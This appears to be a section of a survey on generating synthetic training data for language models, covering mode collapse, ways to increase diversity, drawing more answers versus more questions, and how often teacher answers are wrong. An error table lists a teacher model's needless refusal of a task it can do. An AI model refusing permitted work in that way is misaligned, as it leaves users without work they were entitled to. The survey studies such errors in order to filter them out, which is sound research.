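Most teachers have also gone through post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and usually training on human preferences. This often narrows the range of their outputs, an effect known as mode collapse. One explanation is typicality bias, which means that people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argued for this explanation in 2025, when they introduced a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes the evidence that annotators favor answers to which the base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

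The effect on the trained model follows from a standard formula. Preference training typically raises a reward *r* while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting distribution π₀. The best solution gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). If the reward is a measure of quality plus a bonus α ln π₀(*y*) for typical answers, this becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{\text{quality}(y)/\beta}$$

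If three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. A temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers would have the same effect. Collecting more preferences doesn't help, because a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reproduce their bias. Sampling at a higher temperature can only partly undo the effect, since it acts on one token at a time and also makes invalid tokens more likely.

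The evidence is mixed on which training stage reduces diversity. In the work that Skobelev and colleagues review, preference training reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following. Some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and others during preference training. Using several teachers may not restore diversity, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models give similar outputs to the same prompts.

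Mode collapse is not inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often a model's two independent answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are on average, and divided the result by the same figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model is less diverse than people. On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real survey responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less. Fine-tuning moved both groups toward 1.

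The gap between the two coincidence rates is also provably at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model still is from the data it is learning. A student that learns well from a narrow teacher will therefore become narrow too.

### Asking for variety

Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt rather than the model, asking for several answers with a probability for each. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but when it is asked for five, even a typical response has to contain five jokes.

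The method relies on models having more information about a distribution than their choices reflect. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found such a gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six common families of probability distributions, the model correctly identified the family and parameters specified in a prompt, but its samples did not follow them. When told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better. Of the prompting and decoding methods tested, which need no further training, the best removed only 19% of the error. For choices such as a question's subject or difficulty, a developer can avoid the problem by having a program choose at random and put the result in the prompt.

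Asking for a list also helps when the answers are long. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to a school mathematics problem from GSM8K. It sampled solutions independently, asked for several different ones in a single response (enumeration), or showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for another. The table gives the percentage of distinct n-grams, with average accuracy in brackets.

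| Model | Independent draws | Enumeration | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 (91%) | 68.1 (90%) | 61.8 (87%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.5 (91%) | 73.1 (90%) | 63.4 (91%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 (94%) | 70.2 (92%) | 70.1 (73%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 47.9 (89%) | 66.2 (73%) | 68.0 (87%) |

Enumeration scored best, but it had an unfair advantage because it produced smaller sets, which repeat fewer phrases. The prompt did not specify a number of solutions, and the models gave between two and four usable ones on average, compared with more than four for independent draws. Asking for one solution at a time gave sets of nearly the same size as independent draws, so its gains are more convincing. The solutions also differed in substance. With Qwen3-8B, the share of distinct calculation steps rose from 34.7% to 79.8%, and accuracy did not change.

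The losses of accuracy are harder to explain. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 94% to 73% when it wrote solutions one at a time, while the smaller Qwen3-8B lost none. Troshin and colleagues suggest that some of the loss comes from failures to extract the answer from the text. A developer should therefore test a prompt like this on the actual teacher before generating a whole corpus. Generation time also matters, since independent draws can run in parallel, enumeration needs a single long response, and the one-at-a-time method has to wait for each solution before requesting the next.

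Another common method is to describe a persona in the prompt, such as a nurse or a chess coach, and have the teacher write what that person might ask. A 2024 project proposed a collection of a billion personas for this. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Amiraz and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed pool of personas does not adapt to new subjects, but they don't test this. An experiment that held the source material fixed found no benefit from personas or temperature.

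Greenstein and colleagues use a diversity score to steer the generation itself. Their data teaches a model to call software functions, for example to look up the price of a stock. The teacher proposes several requests, and the program calculates how much each would add to the diversity of the existing set:

$$D(c; E) = \tilde{D}(E \cup \{c\}) - \tilde{D}(E)$$

Here *E* is the existing set, *c* is the candidate, and *D̃* is a measure such as the Vendi score. A language model then reads the scored candidates and writes new instructions for the next round. A filter rejects unrealistic requests, because nonsense could also score highly. The program combines several measures of wording, grammar and meaning by ranking the candidates on each one, so no single measure dominates.

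They used a shorter version of the procedure to choose the details in the requests, such as cities and currencies. They then took 20 values of each type, grouped similar ones and calculated the entropy of the groups. Their corpus scored 4.32, the maximum for 20 items (log₂ 20). ToolACE, an earlier corpus in which US dollars dominated the currencies, scored 3.44 even after a language model had swapped in alternative values. Repeatedly asking a model for values at a temperature of 1 scored only 1.85, the equivalent of fewer than four equally common groups. The perfect score is unsurprising because the procedure had optimized this measure. On a compression-based measure that it had not optimized, the order was the same but the scores were closer, at 0.55 for their corpus, 0.50 for ToolACE and 0.37 for repeated prompting.

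### What reaches the student

More diverse data is useful only if the student learns more from it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoT-Factory*, using records of agents working at a computer's command line. The records contained the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so a specially trained model wrote the reasoning at different temperatures. It had up to eight attempts at each step, and the program kept the first that passed a quality check. For each temperature, the researchers trained a student on the completed records and gave it 50 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each.

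| Temperature | Steps with accepted reasoning | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.3% | 18.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 31.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 32.7% |
| 0.7 | 99.2% | 36.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 38.0% |

The result at temperature 0 is poor because greedy decoding repeats the same text every time, so extra attempts cannot fix a failure. At every temperature above 0, nearly all the steps had accepted reasoning, yet the student's success rate rose by another 6.67 points between 0.3 and 1.0. Zhu and colleagues attribute this rise to a wider range of valid explanations.

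The gain is ten more successes in 150 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the steady rise across the temperatures is more persuasive than the difference between any two. The quality check also removed much of the harm a higher temperature can do, and Zhu and colleagues tested nothing above 1.0, so the result supports sampling at about 1.0 with a good filter, but not higher temperatures or unfiltered data.

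Temperature seemed to matter less in an experiment with Domino, a method that learns the character of a subject from examples and uses it to generate more. In *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated programming problems at five temperatures and trained a student model on each set. They describe the results as relatively stable, which is true of the chance that a single attempt solves a test problem (Pass@1) but not of the chance that at least one of ten attempts does (Pass@10).

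| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.35 | 24.55 |
| 0.4 | 16.77 | 27.54 |
| 0.6 | 15.45 | 29.34 |
| 0.8 | 17.31 | 29.94 |
| 1.0 | 16.53 | 29.34 |

Pass@10 rose by about five points between 0.2 and 0.6 and then levelled off. More varied problems apparently gave the student a wider range of approaches without improving its typical attempt. The wider range is valuable if the student later makes many attempts at each problem, as in reinforcement learning or when a program picks the best of several solutions, but it makes little difference to a user who sees one answer.

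Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, added randomness by disturbing the teacher's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of using temperature. Starting from 100 examples of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, they had Llama-3.1-8B write new ones and trained a much smaller model on the result. The smaller model's accuracy was 62.5% with the original examples only, 64.2% with extra data from temperature sampling and 69.3% with extra data from disturbed activations. On a news dataset, the two methods were closer: temperature sampling raised accuracy from 30.7% to 82.9%, and disturbing the activations raised it to 85.6%. Disturbing the activations requires access to the teacher's internals, which commercial services don't normally provide.

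Steering by a diversity score works through an ordinary text interface. Greenstein and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,793 of their examples and two others on samples of the same size from ToolACE and a similar corpus, APIGen. On a standard test of function calling, the three models scored 85.2%, 77.8% and 77.1%, respectively. The model trained on the new data was slightly worse at recognizing when no function applied, at 92.9% against 95.4% and 97.5%. Its overall lead may not come from diversity alone, because the new examples also included harder distractors, which are functions that resemble the right one but are wrong for the request. The method needs more computation as the corpus grows, because it scores each candidate against every example already there. For larger corpora, Greenstein and colleagues suggest comparing candidates with a random subsample.

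## Is it better to draw more answers or to find more questions?

A developer limited to 32,000 answers could ask the teacher 32,000 questions once each, or 1,000 questions 32 times each. Drawing several answers to the same question, called replication, shows the student different ways to solve a problem without requiring new questions. But later answers increasingly repeat earlier ones, and extra answers don't cover subjects that the questions leave out.

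In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off by keeping the questions and the teacher fixed and varying only the number of answers. They also proposed a mathematical model of why the gains shrink.

### A model of repeated draws

The model treats what a student can learn as a set of separate features, such as a fact, a skill or a way of setting up a problem. In each round, the teacher answers every question once, and a given feature appears somewhere in those answers with probability *q*. The chance that it has appeared within *r* independent rounds is

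$$1-(1-q)^r$$

| Chance per round | 1 round | 8 rounds | 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2 | 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| *q* = 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 28% |

Eight rounds are enough for most of the common features, but most of the rare ones are still missing after 32. A feature with *q* = 0 never appears, however many answers the teacher writes, so it can only come from a new question or a different teacher.

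Guo and colleagues derive test accuracy, *P*(*r*), from these probabilities:

1. Each feature adds a fixed amount to accuracy once it has appeared. With unlimited rounds, accuracy reaches a ceiling, *P*_∞, which includes every feature with *q* above zero.
2. After *r* rounds, the gap to the ceiling is the contribution of the features that have not yet appeared. Each feature counts in proportion to (1 − *q*)ʳ, the chance that it is still missing.
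3. When *r* is large, only features with a small *q* are still likely to be missing. For these, (1 − *q*)ʳ is close to *e*⁻ʳ𐞥.
4. Suppose that the total contribution of features with a probability near *q* is proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}$ when *q* is small, with α positive. For some constant *c*, the gap is then approximately

$$\int_0^\infty c\,q^{\alpha-1}e^{-rq}\,dq = r^{-\alpha}\int_0^\infty c\,u^{\alpha-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

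The right side comes from substituting *u* = *rq*. The remaining integral does not depend on *r*, so it is a constant, *A*, and

$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

If the ceiling is 45%, *A* is 20 points and α is 0.5, accuracy is 25% with one answer per question, 35% with four and 40% with 16. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the gap to the ceiling.

The derivation assumes that one appearance is enough for the student to learn a feature, that the contributions simply add up, and that rounds are independent. Step 4 also assumes a power law, which Guo and colleagues base on earlier research into how neural networks improve with scale. If every feature had about the same *q*, the gap would shrink exponentially and a few dozen answers could close it. The curve would still rise and flatten, so flattening alone doesn't confirm the power law.

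### Up to 32 answers per question

Guo and colleagues used 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics training questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark. The teachers were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the students were Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each teacher answered each question repeatedly at a temperature of 1.2 until it had 32 correct answers, as judged by a model that compared its final answers with a reference. Students then trained on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 correct answers to each question. Questions without enough correct answers dropped out, so the experiment provides little evidence about drawing more answers to the hardest questions.

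The whole project used about two billion tokens of teacher output and more than 500 training runs. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for three of the eight combinations of teacher, student and subject.

| Teacher, student and subject | 1 answer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Llama, mathematics | 29.3 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek, Llama, physics | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
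| Qwen-72B, Qwen-7B, physics | 21.5 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 26.2 |

In the first row, a second answer to each question raised the score by 2.5 points, and the last 16 answers together raised it by 1.9. The weaker teacher's students levelled off sooner. With Qwen-72B as the teacher, the Llama student did no better with 32 answers than with 16 in either subject. It reached about 34% in mathematics, although its teacher scored 46.6%.

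To test the formula, Guo and colleagues fitted it to the results for up to 16 answers and predicted the result for 32. Its average error across the eight combinations was 0.45 percentage points. Assuming no further improvement after 16 answers gave an error of 0.85, and assuming a constant gain for every doubling gave 0.54. The formula predicts well, but its advantage over the constant-gain rule is only 0.09 points, and repeated training runs typically differ by about half a point. Because the constant-gain rule predicts almost as well without a ceiling, these results don't show how close DeepSeek's students were to one.

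More answers also meant more training, because every student made eight passes over its data. A student with 32 answers per question had about 32 times as many training steps as a student with one. Some of the improvement may come from those extra steps rather than from new features. Training a student on one answer per question for equally many steps would help separate the two causes.

### Other ways of drawing the answers

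Guo and colleagues also tried eight variations of this procedure, keeping the questions and teacher the same. On mathematics with DeepSeek and the Qwen student, the variations' average differences from the standard procedure ranged from −0.99 to +0.35 points, with a mean of −0.23. The next table shows six of the variations with the Llama student, each with the number of answers that worked best for it.

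| Procedure | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (temperature 1.2, correct answers only) | 38.6 | 32.7 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 39.5 | 32.7 |
| Temperature 0.001 | 36.3 | 31.7 |
| Choosing the most dissimilar answers | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| A different persona for each answer | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Keeping wrong answers too | 38.8 | 32.5 |
| Rewriting wrong answers to show the mistake and its correction | 38.8 | 32.4 |

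None of them helped consistently. Personas made the wording of the answers more varied, but the Llama student did worse with them in both subjects. With the Qwen teacher and student, personas raised the mathematics score from 33.8 to 34.6.

Removing the judge raised the share of wrong answers in physics from 3.3% to 43.2%, but the Qwen student's score changed little, rising by 0.3 points. It also kept the hard questions in the corpus, which may have offset some of the harm. When Guo and colleagues restricted the unfiltered data to the standard set of questions, 15.4% of the answers were wrong and the score fell by 0.5 points.

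The temperature result nearly agrees with the sweep by Zhu and colleagues in the range that both teams covered, since Zhu and colleagues' student gained only 1.3 points between 0.7 and 1.0. The two results seem to conflict because higher temperatures helped that student overall, but most of its improvement came below 0.7, and Guo and colleagues tested nothing between 0.001 and 0.6.

Both teams also found that almost deterministic sampling did worse. The drop was much larger for Zhu and colleagues, partly because many steps then failed the quality check. They also kept only one explanation per step, so the student had no other versions to add variety.

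For ordinary question answering, Guo and colleagues' result is the better guide, because they trained each student three times and repeated the comparison with other models. It supports avoiding temperatures near zero, but not careful tuning between 0.6 and 1.2. However, they measured average accuracy, whereas in the Domino experiment a higher temperature helped only when the student had ten attempts at each problem.

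The student's size may also limit the benefit. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that sampling at a temperature of 1.0 captures more of a teacher's range but also adds rare and possibly noisy answers. A student with limited capacity struggled to learn from this mix, so adding more data did not bring proportional gains.

### Copies and reruns

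Independently drawn answers to the same question may use different methods, so replication can add information that copying an example cannot. Duplicating every example has much the same effect as training for twice as many epochs. In the coverage model, copies have no value because a feature needs to appear only once.

In practice, repeating the same examples can help a great deal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions for 51,200 steps in each run. Average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a science test was 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples.

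Much of the difference came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass over the training data, it completed only 24% of them before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. More passes stopped helping once the model had memorized the data, and they lowered the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B from a peak of 29% after eight passes to 12% after 128.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that one appearance is enough, and they make the extra training steps in Guo and colleagues' experiment harder to dismiss. Answers their teacher generated at a temperature of 0.001 should be nearly identical, yet the Llama student trained on them scored 36.3 in mathematics, compared with 29.3 from one ordinary answer per question. Unless a single low-temperature answer is much better than an ordinary one, repetition probably accounts for much of that rise.

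Rerunning a whole pipeline with a new random seed also measures how much a result depends on chance. Banerjee and colleagues ran each of their configurations twice, with new seeds for generating the data and for choosing which items to use. Win rates sometimes differed modestly between the two runs, but the order of the data sources and the shape of the curves stayed the same. Guo and colleagues repeated only the training, so their margins don't include the variation that comes from drawing a different set of answers.

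A developer can also merge the outputs of two runs. If both runs used the same questions, the merged corpus is replicated data. If the teacher wrote new questions each time, the second run adds questions, but they may overlap heavily with the first set because they come from the same teacher and prompts.

### New questions at the same budget

To compare drawing more answers with finding more questions, Guo and colleagues trained students on all the real questions, a random half or a random quarter. They drew more answers per question for the smaller sets to keep the total number of examples equal. At the largest budget, for example, one student was trained on all 1,833 mathematics questions with eight answers each, and another on about 458 questions with 32 answers each.

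In physics, the full set was best at every budget. In mathematics, the full set and the quarter-size set did about equally well at the smallest budget, and the full set pulled ahead as the budget grew. Since the smaller sets were random samples of the full one, the added questions should have been no better or worse than those in the smaller sets.

The advantage of finding more questions was clearer in a larger test. Guo and colleagues took science and engineering questions from an Nvidia collection, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. Accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of questions to about 320,000, with one answer each. Drawing more answers for a fixed set of 80,000 or 160,000 questions brought only small gains, and the gap widened as the total number of answers grew.

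Real questions are not always available, so Guo and colleagues also had DeepSeek write new ones from the existing set, using a prompt based on Evol-Instruct. After filtering, they had about four times as many questions. With the same number of answers per question, students trained on the new questions did better than those trained on the originals, but they also had four times as many examples. When Guo and colleagues equalized the totals by drawing four times as many answers to the original questions, students trained on the originals did better.

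This experiment does not rule out all instruction evolution. The prompt asked for a different question of similar difficulty in the same field, which resembles Evol-Instruct's in-breadth step more than the steps that make tasks harder. DeepSeek also had to supply the correct option for each new question, whereas the real questions came with reference answers. If DeepSeek chose wrongly and the judge relied on that choice, the filter would have kept wrong answers and removed right ones.

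The teacher also affects how much new questions help. Kopiczko and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems, then trained Olmo3-7B on their solutions. When they quadrupled the training budget, which allowed for more problems, the best accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher but fell from 21.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one.

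### Why OpenThoughts chose repeated answers

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that having fewer distinct questions did little harm as long as the answers were varied. Their project, OpenThoughts, builds public data for training reasoning models. In more than 1,000 experiments, they changed one step of the pipeline at a time, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They compared average scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science, and carried the best choice forward to the next step.

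For the replication test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. Because the total number of answers stayed at 31,600, going from one answer per question to 16 cut the number of questions from 31,600 to 1,975. Guha and colleagues tested each setting with all duplicate questions kept, with exact copies removed, and with near-copies removed too (fuzzy deduplication). This last method measures how many characters two questions share in the same order, much as ROUGE-L does with words.

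| Subject of the data | Duplicate questions removed | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 39.8 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics | None | 38.3 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Exact copies | 41.7 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Mathematics | Near-copies too | 37.4 | 38.8 | 36.0 |
| Science | None | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Science | Exact copies | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Science | Near-copies too | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

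Using a sixteenth of the questions changed the average by less than two points in every row. It lowered all three scores for mathematics data and raised all the others. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but the lower mathematics scores fit Guo and colleagues' finding that new questions help more than additional answers.

Deduplication had no consistent effect either. Removing exact copies helped in mathematics, but removing near-copies as well usually lowered the score, possibly because changing a single number can create a different mathematics problem with almost the same wording. Without deduplication, the "1 answer" column includes some questions with more than one answer, because a question that occurs three times in the source gets three separately drawn answers.

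The final collection has 1.2 million examples, with 16 answers per question even in mathematics, where one answer per question had scored best. Guha and colleagues chose 16 because it let them enlarge the dataset without finding 16 times as many good questions.

They also tested another kind of variety by mixing questions from several sources. They had already ranked the sources by training a student on each one alone, and they now combined the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 in equal parts. The columns marked "alone" show the average of the same sources' earlier single-source scores.

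| Sources mixed | Code, mixed | Code, alone | Mathematics, mixed | Mathematics, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 36.3 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 35.3 | 33.8 | 34.6 |

Scores for science data also fell, from 33.6 with one source to 30.8 in the largest mix. Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. The "alone" column supports this explanation for code. Each additional source was weaker than the ones before it, but every mix scored at least as high as the average of its sources used alone, so variety itself did no visible harm.

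The mathematics results are harder to explain. The two best sources scored 38.1 and 37.4 separately but only 34.3 together, so poor sources can't explain the drop. The two may combine badly, or the drop may be partly chance.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The source-mixing result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' findings. Every mix had the same number of examples, and adding sources meant replacing good questions with worse ones, whereas Guo and colleagues added questions of the same quality.

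The replication results differ, and budget size explains only part of the difference. Guo and colleagues went down to 458 questions with 32 answers each, while the smallest OpenThoughts set had 1,975 questions with 16 answers each, so its answers may have been less repetitive. But in Guo and colleagues' larger test, adding answers was still not competitive with adding new questions, even with 80,000 questions.

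The choice of tests probably matters more. Guo and colleagues tested students on questions from the same collection as the training questions. A new physics question can introduce a law or technique that a test question may need and that no answer to the other training questions would mention. OpenThoughts used separate benchmarks and long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. If the student was mainly learning general habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, a new answer to an old question could teach those habits about as well as a new question. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

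Evidence from another Nvidia project favors finding more questions, though drawing more answers also helped. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to build seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and tested student models on separate mathematics and coding benchmarks. They fitted average accuracy to the logarithms of the number of questions and the number of answers per question. With both on a common scale, the weight was 4.83 for questions and 2.64 for answers.

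Those weights are uncertain because they come from fitting three numbers to only seven datasets, and they don't compare equal budgets. The last step is easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues kept the number of questions about the same and nearly doubled the answers per question, and the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 41.3 to 49.3. They recommend drawing more answers as a practical alternative once good new questions become hard to find.

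Developers often do both. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes 172,000 distinct questions with an average of 8.3 answers each for the first stage of its code training, and 79,000 questions with an average of 17.6 answers each for the second. The evidence supports adding new questions first if they are as good as the existing ones and come with reliable reference answers. If the new questions are weaker, or the teacher has to derive them from the existing ones, drawing more answers to the existing questions may be a better use of the same budget.

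## How often are the teacher's answers wrong, and does it matter?

In an early check of teacher-written data, one member of the *Self-Instruct* team read 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one of its instances. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was correct and acceptable in 58%. Only 54% of the items were valid in all three respects. The team still considered the rest useful, because most had the right format or were partly correct.

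Honovich and colleagues audited 200 items and found 113 correct. They put each faulty item in a single category, so their figures also give the teacher's error rate on sound questions. Excluding the 9 items with incomprehensible instructions and the 35 with mismatched inputs leaves 156, of which the teacher answered 43 (28%) wrongly. For Self-Instruct, the same rate must lie between 24% and 32%, because between 71% and 79% of its items had both a valid instruction and a suitable input. About half of the faulty items in Honovich and colleagues' sample had a bad question, so a better answer could not have fixed them.

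Both checks concern early teachers, GPT-3 from 2020 and text-davinci-002 from 2022. Newer corpora have fewer errors, but still a noticeable number. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human check of 150 generated programming tasks. Of these, 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct reference solution, and 87.3% had correct expected test outputs, which the pipeline had chosen by vote. Of the wrong outputs, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying how to read input and print results, which produced tests with an empty expected output. A simple rule now rejects such tasks.

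*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) describes a medical corpus of about 534,000 examples. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the questions and all of the answers. One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version and rejected ten. Six items contained a factual error, four an unsafe recommendation and ten an ambiguous question, with some overlap. The team then changed the pipeline and had two LLM judges screen about 200 items from each of the corpus's four parts. One judge flagged 12.2% of items and the other 9.7%, weighted by the size of each part.

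Those two figures are less reliable than their agreement suggests. In the 60 items the clinician had read, each judge found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. Both judges also read the same generated patient cases, but one reported factual errors in 26% of them and the other in 8%.

Error rates also depend on how hard the questions are. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, with its long reasoning mode off. Of the 48,000 answers, 25,778 (54%) were wrong. The same teacher would do far better on school arithmetic, so a developer can't apply one corpus's error rate to another.

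### Which errors can a program catch?

A single error rate combines faults that need different checks. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact or result | Sydney as the capital of Australia | A reference answer, a trusted source or, for calculations and programs, code |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 16/64 is 1/4 "because the sixes cancel" | A check of every step, but not a reference answer |
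| Ignored constraint | A 90-word reply to a request for at most 50 words | Code for length and format, a reader or judge for tone and meaning |
| Unanswerable instruction | "Summarize the attached article", with no article | Code if a required part is missing, otherwise a careful reader |
| Needless refusal | "I am unable to translate text" from a model that can | Phrase matching for most refusals, a reader or judge for whether one is justified |

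The classes overlap. If an instruction is unanswerable, declining to answer may be the best response, and a confident answer is then the error.

Reference answers can also be wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave the teacher eight attempts and dropped the question if it never chose the option marked as correct. This removed 8.4% of the questions with human labels, and 7.7% and 8.2% of two sets that the teacher had labeled. For most of the dropped questions, every recorded attempt chose the same other option, which could mean that either the label or the teacher was wrong. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, failed to reach the human label for only 5.6% of the questions that had one, so some of the teacher's failures were probably its own mistakes. The open-ended questions had no marked answer, so the team could not filter them this way.

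Checking only the final answer also misses faulty reasoning, which can harm the student. Some pipelines show the teacher the correct answer, then have it write the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on such reasoning made students less accurate, even when every example led to a verified answer. The students also learned to justify an answer after the fact.

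Test scores may not reveal this kind of damage. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines a medical model's reasoning step by step, before and after it trained on a teacher's reasoning. On 784 questions the model answered correctly both times, the share of wrong steps, excluding those the check could not settle, rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A benchmark that grades only final answers would show no change on those questions, but a doctor reading the explanations would see more mistakes.

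### What happened when OpenThoughts removed wrong answers

Guha and colleagues tested answer filters as one step of the OpenThoughts pipeline. For each subject, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers. They applied a filter, drew 31,600 examples from what remained, and trained a student on them. For comparison, they trained one student on a random half of the answers and another on all 63,200. The scores are averages over the same eight tests as before.

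| Answers kept | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| In agreement with the most common answer | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| Chosen by a simple text classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |

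No filter clearly beat keeping every answer, so Guha and colleagues left filtering out of their final pipeline. For their earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, they had removed wrong answers by comparing answers with references and running tests on code.

Keeping everything meant training on twice as much data, so the random half is the fairer comparison. Relative to it, the two correctness checks lowered scores for mathematics and science data by 0.6 to 1.6 points and raised scores for code data by 0.9 and 1.5. The standard errors are around half a point, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gains for code are also doubtful because keeping the shortest answers and keeping the longest both beat the random half, which suggests that the random half's score was unusually low.

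The clearest loss from checking correctness was in mathematics, where the check should have been most useful. On the mathematics tests, the student trained on mathematics answers that GPT-4o-mini had approved scored 61.4, while the student trained on the random half scored 64.8.

### Why a filter can fail to help

One likely reason is that the check was poor. GPT-4o-mini was given the question and the answer but no reference solution, and it was much weaker at math than the teacher it was grading.

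A weak check can also shift the corpus toward easy questions while leaving many wrong answers to the hard ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the teacher gets 80% of the easy questions right, the judge keeps 82% of its answers to them, and the share that are wrong falls from 20% to 12%. If the teacher gets 30% of the hard questions right, the judge keeps only 62% of its answers, and more than half of those are still wrong.

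A perfect check would remove even more of the hard examples. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares a student trained on 1,000 reasoning traces with one trained on only the 421 that ended in a correct answer. The student trained on all the traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 43.3% for the other, and 53.3% compared with 33.3% on HMMT, another competition. The filter had mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems. But the student trained on all the traces also had more than twice as many examples, and 6.7 points on AIME is only two of its 30 problems. In Guo and colleagues' test without a judge, wrong answers did lower the student's score by half a point when the questions were the same.

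Wrong answers can also contain useful reasoning. Yu and colleagues split their 48,000 answers by whether the final result was correct and trained separate students on each part. Across four base models, students trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of students trained only on correct ones. The two groups' average scores on tests of science, code and general reasoning usually differed by about a point, in either direction. An answer classed as wrong could still include many correct steps and one slip. The set of wrong answers was also 16% larger, which may have slightly helped the students trained on it.

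The students did not simply memorize the wrong results. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the training problems. It solved 36.4% after training on correct answers and 34.6% after training only on wrong answers. One possible explanation is that the wrong answers to a problem often differ, so training makes no single wrong result much more likely. This would not apply to a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

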